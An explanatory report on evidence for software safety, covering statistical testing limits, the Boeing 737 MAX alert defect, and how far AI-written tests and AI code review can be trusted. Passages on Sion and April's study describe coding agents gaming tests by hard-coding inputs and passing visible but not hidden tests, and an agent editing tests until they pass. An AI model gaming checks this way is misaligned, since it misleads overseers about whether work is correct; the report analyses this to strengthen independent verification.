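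*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, found a sign of overreliance among doctors who received suggestions while still questioning the patient.

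Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers concluded that the doctors were not simply adopting the model's assessments. However, the comparison did not measure how many wrong outputs the doctors caught, which a manufacturer needs to know before it relies on users as a safeguard.

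The pump manufacturer can test this by asking nurses to run a simulated shift, freezing the display without warning and counting how many notice before the patient would be harmed. It only needs to show that the true share of missed freezes is well below 40%, not that it is 5%. If nurses missed 40% of freezes, the chance that six out of six would notice is 0.6⁶, or less than 5%. Even a small trial could therefore be informative, provided that the nurses are as busy as on a real ward and do not know what the researchers are testing, because nurses who expect a fault will look for one.

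### Accepting the error rate of a learned model

For a learned model, the known defect is usually an error rate, and the manufacturer has to decide how high a rate it can accept. It can calculate this from the amount of harm it will tolerate. In the earlier invented example of a pump whose model predicts blocked lines, suppose the manufacturer will tolerate at most 0.3 serious harms a year from missed blockages. If its pumps face 10,000 blockages a year and one missed blockage in 2,000 causes serious harm, it can tolerate up to 600 missed blockages a year, a miss rate of 6%.

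The manufacturer should write down this threshold and a limit on false alarms before testing the model. A model can find more blockages by raising the alarm more often, but nurses who hear too many false alarms may stop responding. Because chance affects the measured miss rate, the upper end of the plausible range for the true rate must also be below 6%.

Suppose the test contains 1,000 blockages, 900 in adults and 100 in small children, and the model misses 40 of them (4%). It misses 27 of the adult blockages (3%) and 13 of the children's (13%). The plausible range for the adult miss rate is about 2% to just over 4%, which passes. For children, the range is about 7% to 21%, so even the low end is above the limit.

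An overall threshold would have hidden this, because children account for only a tenth of the cases. The manufacturer could restrict the model to adults and keep the old pressure alarm for children, or collect more data from children and retrain. If it retrains, it must test both groups again. It also needs to deliberately sample enough people from small groups, because with only 10 children in the test, the model could have detected all their blockages by luck.

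The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. It does not set a single acceptable error rate for all devices. The draft is not binding, and a manufacturer should check for a final version before relying on its wording. The FDA finalised separate guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan could cover retraining the blockage model for children and include the 6% limit for each group.

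### The Boeing 737 MAX alert

Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert on the 737 MAX involved a faulty repair and a decision to ship with a known defect. Much of the record comes from the US House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020.

Two sensors on the 737 MAX measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to appear when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard on the MAX, as it had been on the previous model, the 737 NG, since 2006. Airlines could also buy a dial that displayed the angle, but fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

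Boeing's supplier, Collins, wrote the alert's software. In November 2014, after some confusion over the requirement, Boeing confirmed that the alert should not depend on the optional dial, and Collins delivered versions that worked this way. In May 2015 Boeing reported a different problem: the alert could appear at the same time as a flag showing that there was no valid sensor reading, which made the alert meaningless. Collins fixed this in July by making the software show the alert only if the dial was displayed, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial.

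Boeing retested the software, found that the repair had fixed the flag problem and closed the report on 29 July 2015. Nobody noticed that the repair had also undone the November decision.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In August, three months after airlines began flying it, Boeing found during tests that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not adversely affect safety and that the repair could wait for the next planned software update, due in 2020 with a new variant, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed. Boeing said that engineers, pilots and crew operations specialists had reviewed the matter, and that its senior leaders did not learn of it until after the first crash.

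Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or the pilots about the defect in the alert. In October 2017 one employee wrote to a colleague, "I still think we need a bulletin". The colleague preferred a less urgent kind of notice, because Boeing did not consider the defect a safety issue and pilots had no specific procedure to follow without the alert. Boeing prepared that notice but never sent it. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, with a manual that described the alert as working. By late October, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert.

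On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. A replacement sensor on the left side was misaligned by about 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed to trigger the alert. The false reading activated MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down and relied on a single sensor. The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors and found that its absence made the failure harder for the crew to diagnose. The same sensor had caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew saw no alert they could record to point the engineers to it.

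After the crash, Boeing told the FAA about the defect and brought the repair forward. It gave Collins revised requirements on 14 November, and the FAA certified the new software 103 days later, on 25 February 2019. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, also without a working alert. When the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with the new software. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' conclusions, which list the missing alert as a contributing factor. The US National Transportation Safety Board disputed the Ethiopian report.

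Boards at both Boeing and the FAA reviewed the defect again after the Lion Air crash and still found no unsafe condition. Their view is defensible if the question is whether pilots can fly safely without the alert, since it required no specific action from them. The Indonesian investigators were considering an aircraft that also had a misaligned sensor and a system that relied on it. The alert mattered most for finding another fault, including on the ground, and an assessment of the alert alone could easily miss that. This does not prove that a working alert would have saved either flight. KNKT defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and it does not rank the nine factors by importance.

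The "no worse than what it replaces" test would have been harder to pass, because the alert worked on the 737 NG. The FAA's acting administrator told Congress in July 2019 that safety regulations had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX. Boeing's internal finding that the defect was safe therefore did not entitle the company to keep delivering affected aircraft. The committee knew of no FAA penalty for the defect. Its chair, DeFazio, and the chair of its aviation subcommittee, Larsen, later asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine why the FAA had not acted.

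## What passing tests say about defects nobody has found

The case for shipping the hypothetical pump update with D1, the frozen display, depends on whether tests can rule out 160 freezes a year, or one in every 25,000 infusions. The same tests are the manufacturer's main evidence about defects nobody has found.

### How much a clean run can rule out

Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures wants to know how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible. By convention, that means a chance below 5%, so the limit lies where:

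(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To claim no more than one failure in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The pump manufacturer needs 75,000 to rule out a freeze rate above one in 25,000 infusions. Even if its own estimate of one freeze in 200,000 is right, the chance of at least one freeze in 75,000 trials is 31%. A single freeze raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the manufacturer would then need roughly 119,000 trials in total with no second freeze.

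*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the software is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

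### Claims too strong to test

An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that the requirement is met takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

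Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 with a different calculation. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested one unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000, although cost rarely allows more than ten. Running tests faster than real time helps if a system receives few inputs, but a flight control system handles ten or more a second.

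In Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument about the limits of testing and thought it still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this raised doubts about whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also rejected the claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can afford.

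Aviation's software guidance set no numerical target for software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. It relied instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. By 2011 other engineers were using the same argument to defend the guidance, since nobody could demonstrate that software met a numerical target anyway. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

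### Other grounds for confidence

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification for every input. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A proof that the pump follows its dosing specification would not help if the specification had the wrong units. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

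Some systems use redundancy: several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that this chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

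In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Testing is unlikely to reveal a modest dependence between versions. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, yet anyone who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still found clear evidence that redundancy gives some gain over a single version.

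Redundancy is more convincing when one part is very simple. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design for which an assessor can combine the evidence with simple arithmetic. Suppose a complex controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and is backed up by a cut-off so simple that it may contain no faults. If the assessor is 99% sure that the cut-off is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. The 99% needs its own justification, perhaps from a proof. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s similarly never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability.

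Millions of hours in service can support a stronger claim than any laboratory testing, provided that users report the failures. The record of a similar product, or of the method that produced it, is weaker evidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the method fails on the next product.

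Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessor already had reason to believe about the software. Few people can state these prior beliefs in full, so the conservative version requires only some of them and assumes the worst case consistent with those.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the failure probability is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. Raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1 then takes about 8,300 clean trials instead of 30,000. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33,000, so the saving comes entirely from the initial confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*,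 apply the approach to the chance that software will handle its next *m* demands without failure. They warn that the worst case differs between claims, so an assessor can't assume that a starting point that is cautious for one claim is cautious for another.

### Test miles for automated vehicles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

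| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving has to be supplemented with simulation, focused tests of hardware and software, and pilot projects, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

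Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo reported a combined total of about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles for 2024, according to figures cited in a 2026 paper by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). That is a seventh of the distance in the first row for deaths, but well over the distances there for injuries and crashes. However, a company can add up its miles under the 3/*n* rule only if two conditions hold, and in practice they usually don't.

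### Trials must resemble real use

When the RAND report appeared, Peter Bishop noted on a system safety mailing list that about a million miles would be enough for crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this held only if the cars drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Engineers call these conditions the operational profile, which lists the situations a system meets and how often it meets each one.

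A large test can be misleading if it doesn't match how often each operating condition occurs in use. Suppose the pump manufacturer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, but only 300 of them on battery power, while hospitals give 20% of infusions on battery. The battery trials alone support a limit of 3/300, or 1 in 100, so failures on battery could affect up to 1 in 500 of all infusions. The limit calculated from all 30,000 trials would be 1 in 10,000.

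Difficult tests are often better at finding defects than typical ones, but they do not measure a failure rate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of dangerous situations in which other road users do something surprising. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and their stated purpose is to check the car's competence, not to estimate its crash rate.

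### The software must stay the same

A test run without failures is evidence about the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no upper limit to how much worse a repair might have made the software, and that the only way to regain confidence from testing is to run the new version for a long time. If engineers can show that the change was small and isolated, the old results still have some value as prior evidence, but they cannot simply be counted in *n*.

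Waymo aims to complete its collision tests within several weeks of choosing a software candidate, so its road miles accumulate over many versions. A coding agent can change a product several times a day, and at that pace no version goes through many trials. The pump maker can avoid the problem by freezing the release version and testing it again. Running 30,000 simulated infusions at a minute each would take three weeks on one machine or five hours on a hundred.

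### Why 10,000 AI-written tests are not 10,000 trials

The model that wrote the pump's tests did not draw them at random from what happens on wards, so the 3/*n* rule does not apply to them. The model could easily produce 10,000 tests, but if all passed, they would not establish the limit of about 1 in 3,300 that the rule gives for 10,000 random tests. Many may be near copies, such as the same infusion at 50, 51 and 52 millilitres an hour, and a program that handles one correctly will almost certainly handle the others.

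Suppose the 10,000 tests cover only 200 distinct situations, and the software either passes or fails all the tests in each. The manufacturer then has only 200 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. That limit also assumes that the 200 situations represent real use. If no test includes a clock change, the passes provide no evidence about how the software handles one. This gap is more likely to matter if a similar model wrote the code and left out the same case.

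Salako and Zhao model this dependence with λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. When failures are rare and λ is 0.99, 10,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and when λ is 1, they provide only as much as a single test. An assessor seldom knows λ, and assuming independence without checking can make the result "extremely optimistic". Salako and Zhao's companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, more clean tests will eventually lower it. A plausible reason is that a very long clean run is also consistent with the tests all being alike.

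### When the rate of discovery falls

Teams normally find and repair defects throughout testing, so they rarely test one unchanged version for long. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. They assume that the tests resemble real use and that reliability improves in a regular pattern. Most also assume that repairs work.

The defects that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units of running time to 74,364, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program to the level of reliability that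 a flight system needs. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. This figure comes from a different calculation than the earlier one and matches it by coincidence.

A team can use such a model to decide when to stop repairing. It might set a target before testing starts and stop once the model's estimate passes that target, provided the model's earlier predictions were accurate. The team can then freeze the version and begin the clean run.

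A drop in new defects is a poor reason to stop testing because the count also drops when people test less. Suppose testers find 20 defects in one week and 5 in a week a month later. If they ran the software for 400 hours in the first week and 100 in the second, they found one defect every 20 hours both times, and the software has not improved. Counting defects per hour of running time reveals this, but it doesn't reveal whether a team keeps repeating tests the software has already passed. A manager can check for that by giving the software to new testers or by drawing fresh trials from the operational profile. If the discovery rate jumps, the old testers had run out of ideas or energy.

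### What the approver may write about the pump

Suppose, in the invented case, that the manufacturer runs 30,000 simulated infusions on the release version, sampled from hospital records, and every one delivers the right dose. The approver may write:

"In 30,000 simulated infusions on this version, sampled from hospital use, we found no wrong dose. If the trials are independent and representative, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a wrong dose is at most 1 in 10,000 per infusion. At 4 million infusions a year, these trials alone cannot rule out as many as 400 wrong doses."

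The approver may not write that no serious defects remain, or that the update is 95% certain to be safe. The approver also may not add the 10,000 AI-written tests to the total to make it 40,000, but the record can list them separately, with the behaviours they check. "No wrong dose" covers only what the oracle compared. A simulation that checks the dose but not the log would pass 30,000 times with D2, the timestamp defect, still in the software.

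To bring the limit down to one wrong dose a year, the manufacturer would need 12 million clean trials. A hundred machines could run them in about 12 weeks. The main doubt would then be whether the simulator behaves like a pump on a ward. The manufacturer could start to check this by releasing the update to a few hospitals first.

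## Using AI-written tests and AI code review as evidence

The 10,000 AI-written tests for the invented pump update cannot establish an upper limit on its failure rate, but each one can show that the pump does a particular thing correctly. A test shows this only if its expected answer is right and the test would fail if the pump were wrong. The release authority also has an AI reviewer's report, which lists no serious faults in the code.

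### Why a builder's own tests are weak evidence

A coding agent can read a specification, write the program and its tests, and repair the program until every test passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways these passing results can mislead.

If the agent misreads the specification, the same error can appear in both the code and the tests. Suppose the pump's specification requires the rate to return to "the previous value" after a bolus (a single larger dose). The writer meant the rate just before the bolus, but the agent takes it to mean the rate the nurse first set. The code then restores the wrong rate, and the test passes because it checks for that same rate. More tests based on the same misreading would not reveal the mistake.

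Passing the tests can also become the agent's target. The agent stops when the tests pass, but many wrong programs pass any given set of tests. Sion and April cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which coding agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden tests that combined several functions. Some programs had the test inputs hard-coded. The "evaluation gap" measures this effect as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests drawn from the same specification. If 98 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 80 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 18 percentage points.

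Even a builder that has made no mistake tests only the cases it thought of. Untested behaviour may work today, but a later change could break it without any test failing. A pump manufacturer that reruns the same tests for every update would leave the same cases untested each time.

### Four gaps between the need and the product in use

Sion and April split the gap between what people need and what the software does in use into four smaller gaps. The pump examples here are invented.

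| Gap | Lies between | Pump example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | Doctors time doses from the log, but the specification never mentions clock changes | A person who knows the need approves what the team must demonstrate |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The battery alarm should sound at 20% charge but sounds at 12% | Checking the program against the specification |
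| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | No visible test changes the rate during an alarm | Tests that the builder never sees |
| Model | Assumptions about the surroundings and actual use | Designers assumed mains power, but porters move patients on battery | Reports from use |

Checking against the specification can close only the conformance gap, and testing rarely closes it completely because it covers a sample of conditions. If D2, the timestamp defect, exists because the specification never mentions clock changes, the pump could pass 10,000 tests that a model derived from that specification and still have the defect. An AI verifier might flag the omission, but someone who knows how hospitals use the log has to decide what should happen when the clocks change.

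### An experiment with a separate verifier

Sion and April tested whether a separate AI verifier finds more faults than the builder's own tests. They used three small Python services with ten requirements each: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. The services had 46 planted faults in total, each a small edit that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Sion and April wrote the first service, and AI models from two other companies wrote the other two.

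The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and tests for it. A verifier then wrote separate tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. In the fullest version, the verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests, and the verifier then read the code and added more. The researchers ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

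| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Bookings | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, with the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and then code | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, specification and then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

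The percentages are shares of the planted faults found. The fullest same-model verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven (*p* = 0.006). But on the loans service, the builder's tests and all the same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The documents service shows where the gain came from. Its program had to recognise repeated payment requests by the user's identity, even if the user had logged in again. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Two planted faults tied the record of a request to the login session instead of the user. Over five runs, there were ten chances to catch these faults. The builder's tests missed all ten, while the verifier caught six.

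Incomplete testing was the only one of the three weaknesses to appear. The builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so neither a shared misreading nor gaming of the tests can explain the result.

Working from the specification first also exposed ambiguities. The verifier produced at least one open question in 91.1% of the runs that included this step. No run produced the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, although Sion and April use that question to illustrate what a verifier should leave for a person to settle.

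GPT-5.5, the verifier from another provider, found no more faults on average than the builder's own tests. The study used only one pair of models, so it doesn't show whether a second provider adds little in general or whether this model was weaker at the task. GPT-5.5 did better than the builder's tests on bookings but worse on the other two services, so the two sets of tests missed partly different faults, and using both would have caught more than either alone.

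### The gate that blocked correct programs

The researchers also tried the tests as a release gate that blocked any program that failed a test. Every program was correct, so every block was a mistake. With the fullest same-model verifier, the gate blocked 14 of 15 programs.

Six of these 14 blocks, and just over half of the blocks across all four versions of the verifier, came from a fault in the harness, the software that runs the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them crashed, whatever program it was testing. Of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid, 282 had failed for this reason. With the fault corrected, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 programs. After the researchers also removed tests that failed on the correct reference program, it blocked 2, both because of tests that required a particular way of handling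 unusual passwords when the specification didn't set one.

False oracles made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, but even a small error rate has a large effect when any failure stops the gate. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong test. At the same rate, the pump's 10,000 tests would include about 100 that fail on correct software. A team with 100 false failures and a deadline will be tempted to let the coding agent edit the tests until they pass, and the agent would then be certifying its own work again.

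The builder's objections can be useful, though. In one run it correctly rejected a batch of counterexamples because the verifier's tests had run without their arguments. A person should therefore read such objections, but the builder should not be able to change the tests in response to them.

The builder never produced a faulty program, so the study cannot show how often the gate would stop a bad release. The planted faults may differ from the ones agents really make, and the three small services are far simpler than a pump. AI models also reviewed the hidden tests, and no human checked the two services that other models had written. The verifiers that read the code were also shown planted faults that their tests had missed, and could add tests for them. The builder had no such help, so part of the improvement may come from the extra work and not from the fresh context.

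### How many bugs an AI reviewer finds

Code review has a larger benchmark, CRBugBench, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* from bugs that people had confirmed and repaired. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code collections at one large company. In each task, an agent reviews the change that introduced a bug, without being told that there is one, and ranks its findings by severity. Three AI judges then decide by majority whether a finding matches the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their decisions agreed closely with the researchers'.

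The top five comments from the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the open-source bugs. The agent identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged into the main code, but 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. The lower figure is more relevant to a release because those bugs had already escaped one review. The best agent in February 2026 found 47.7% overall, so such figures go out of date quickly.

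Suppose, as an illustration, that one change in ten contains a serious bug, the agent names 64.2% of these bugs, and it never raises a false alarm. The chance that a change with a clean report contains a bug is then:

(0.1 × 0.358) ÷ (0.1 × 0.358 + 0.9) ≈ 3.8%

The clean report lowers the estimated risk of a serious bug from 10% to 3.8%. That is useful, but about four in every 100 changes with clean reports would still have a serious bug. A team cannot get the true figures for its own product from the benchmark, because every benchmark task contains a bug and the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found.

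Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private industry code. Only 22.8% of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. A pump's code is also private, and a frozen display may well depend on how several parts interact, so the pump's manufacturer should not rely on the open-source figure.

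Across the models that the researchers analysed, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. They also treated written descriptions of the code as accurate. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the change's description and a comment in the code both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. Since coding agents write fluent descriptions of their own changes, a manufacturer could have the reviewer examine the code once without those descriptions.

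Other things being equal, the odds of finding a bug in a change meant to repair an earlier one were about half those for a change that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the repair works and pay less attention to what else it might break. Boeing's retest of its cockpit alert went wrong in a similar way. The pump update includes such a repair, for the old alarm fault.

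A combined figure of 82.1% for humans and the agent should be interpreted cautiously. About half of the bugs are in the benchmark because human reviewers caught them, so humans score about 50% by construction. The agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which brings the total to 82.1%. Nobody measured what people find when they can see the agent's comments.

Developers' acceptance of a tool's comments is even weaker evidence. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier tool at the appliance maker Beko, where developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the tool missed.

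### A good score from a poor checker

A study at the automotive company AUMOVIO shows how an automated check can favour AI-written code without establishing that the code is safer. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant they built with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. Developers could run the verification tool on any code, even code the assistant had not chosen to check. The researchers gave developers this control because a model is badly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny.

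The researchers compared generated code with production code written by AUMOVIO's engineers, using 822 functions. In C, the best model averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function, while the engineers averaged 2.45. But the checker only searched for patterns in the text, such as a test that a value exists before the program uses it. Engineers often omit that test because another part of the program already guarantees the value. The model added such tests everywhere and scored better. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did best, with 0.84 violations per function.

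The researchers did not compile the generated functions or test whether they worked, so "fewer rule violations than human code" in a release record would not be evidence that the software is safe. The extra tests also take up memory and can make timing harder to analyse, which matters in a car's small computers.

Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks. When asked which tool they used most, they gave verification four of ten votes and the other two tools three each, a difference too small to mean much. More informatively, some ran the verification tool on human-written code, and only one of the nine said the assistant's output always followed the rules.

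### When two checks miss the same fault

The pump manufacturer may hope that the AI reviewer will catch what the AI-written tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 15% of faults and the review misses 28%, close to the rates in the two studies. Of 1,000 faults, the tests would miss 150. If the misses are independent, the review would miss 42 of those 150, so both checks would miss 4.2% of all faults.

Faults that are hard to test for may also be hard to see in a review. If the review misses 60% of the faults that the tests missed, 90 faults escape, or 9% of the total, more than twice as many. The review's overall miss rate would still be 28% if it also missed 190 of the 850 faults that the tests caught. A manager who sees only the two separate rates could not tell these cases apart. In the worst case, the review would find none of the faults that the tests missed, and all 150 would escape.

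To measure the overlap, the manufacturer has to run both checks on the same large set of faults and count those that both miss. If the tests miss 15% of 46 faults, about seven are left for the review. If the review then missed four of those seven, its true miss rate on faults that the tests miss could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. If it missed 90 of 150, the range would be about 52% to 68%.

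Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed together. AI models may have even more in common than human programmers do, including much of their training data. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

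CRBugBench reports similar results. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 49.0% of the bugs that people had discovered after the code was merged. Pooling three reviews by that model raised this to 53.6%, and pooling reviews by three different models reached 52.8%, so extra reviews helped a little but using different models gave no further gain.

A check that works differently from the others is more likely to catch what they missed. If a technician collects the fluid from the pump in a measuring cylinder, the result does not depend on how a language model interpreted the specification. The technician still needs the right expected volume, which should come from the clinical requirement and not from the AI-written test.

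Independence also depends on who controls the check. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt these to AI agents. In their version, the verifier should not see the builder's reasoning or tests, the builder's process should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's goal should not depend on the builder's success. An AI reviewer fails the managerial condition if the coding agent decides when to call it, even if the reviewer comes from another company.

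### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests can detect faults in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

Suppose the pump should sound an alarm when its battery charge falls below 20%, and two tests check it at 10% and 50%. Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests run, and these two tests reach 100% because they run both outcomes, alarm and no alarm. But both tests would also pass if a mutant moved the limit to 12%, which would give a nurse much less warning. Tests at 19% and 20% would expose that mutant.

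In *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation*, Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski (2025) asked six AI models to write tests for a small shopping-cart program. With the full code and step-by-step prompts, the models' tests averaged 96.3% branch coverage but detected only 57% of the mutants. A professional developer's tests reached 98% coverage and detected 44%. The study used one small program and models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence on whether AI or people write better tests today. It does show that high coverage alone is poor evidence that tests will detect faults, whether AI or a person wrote them.

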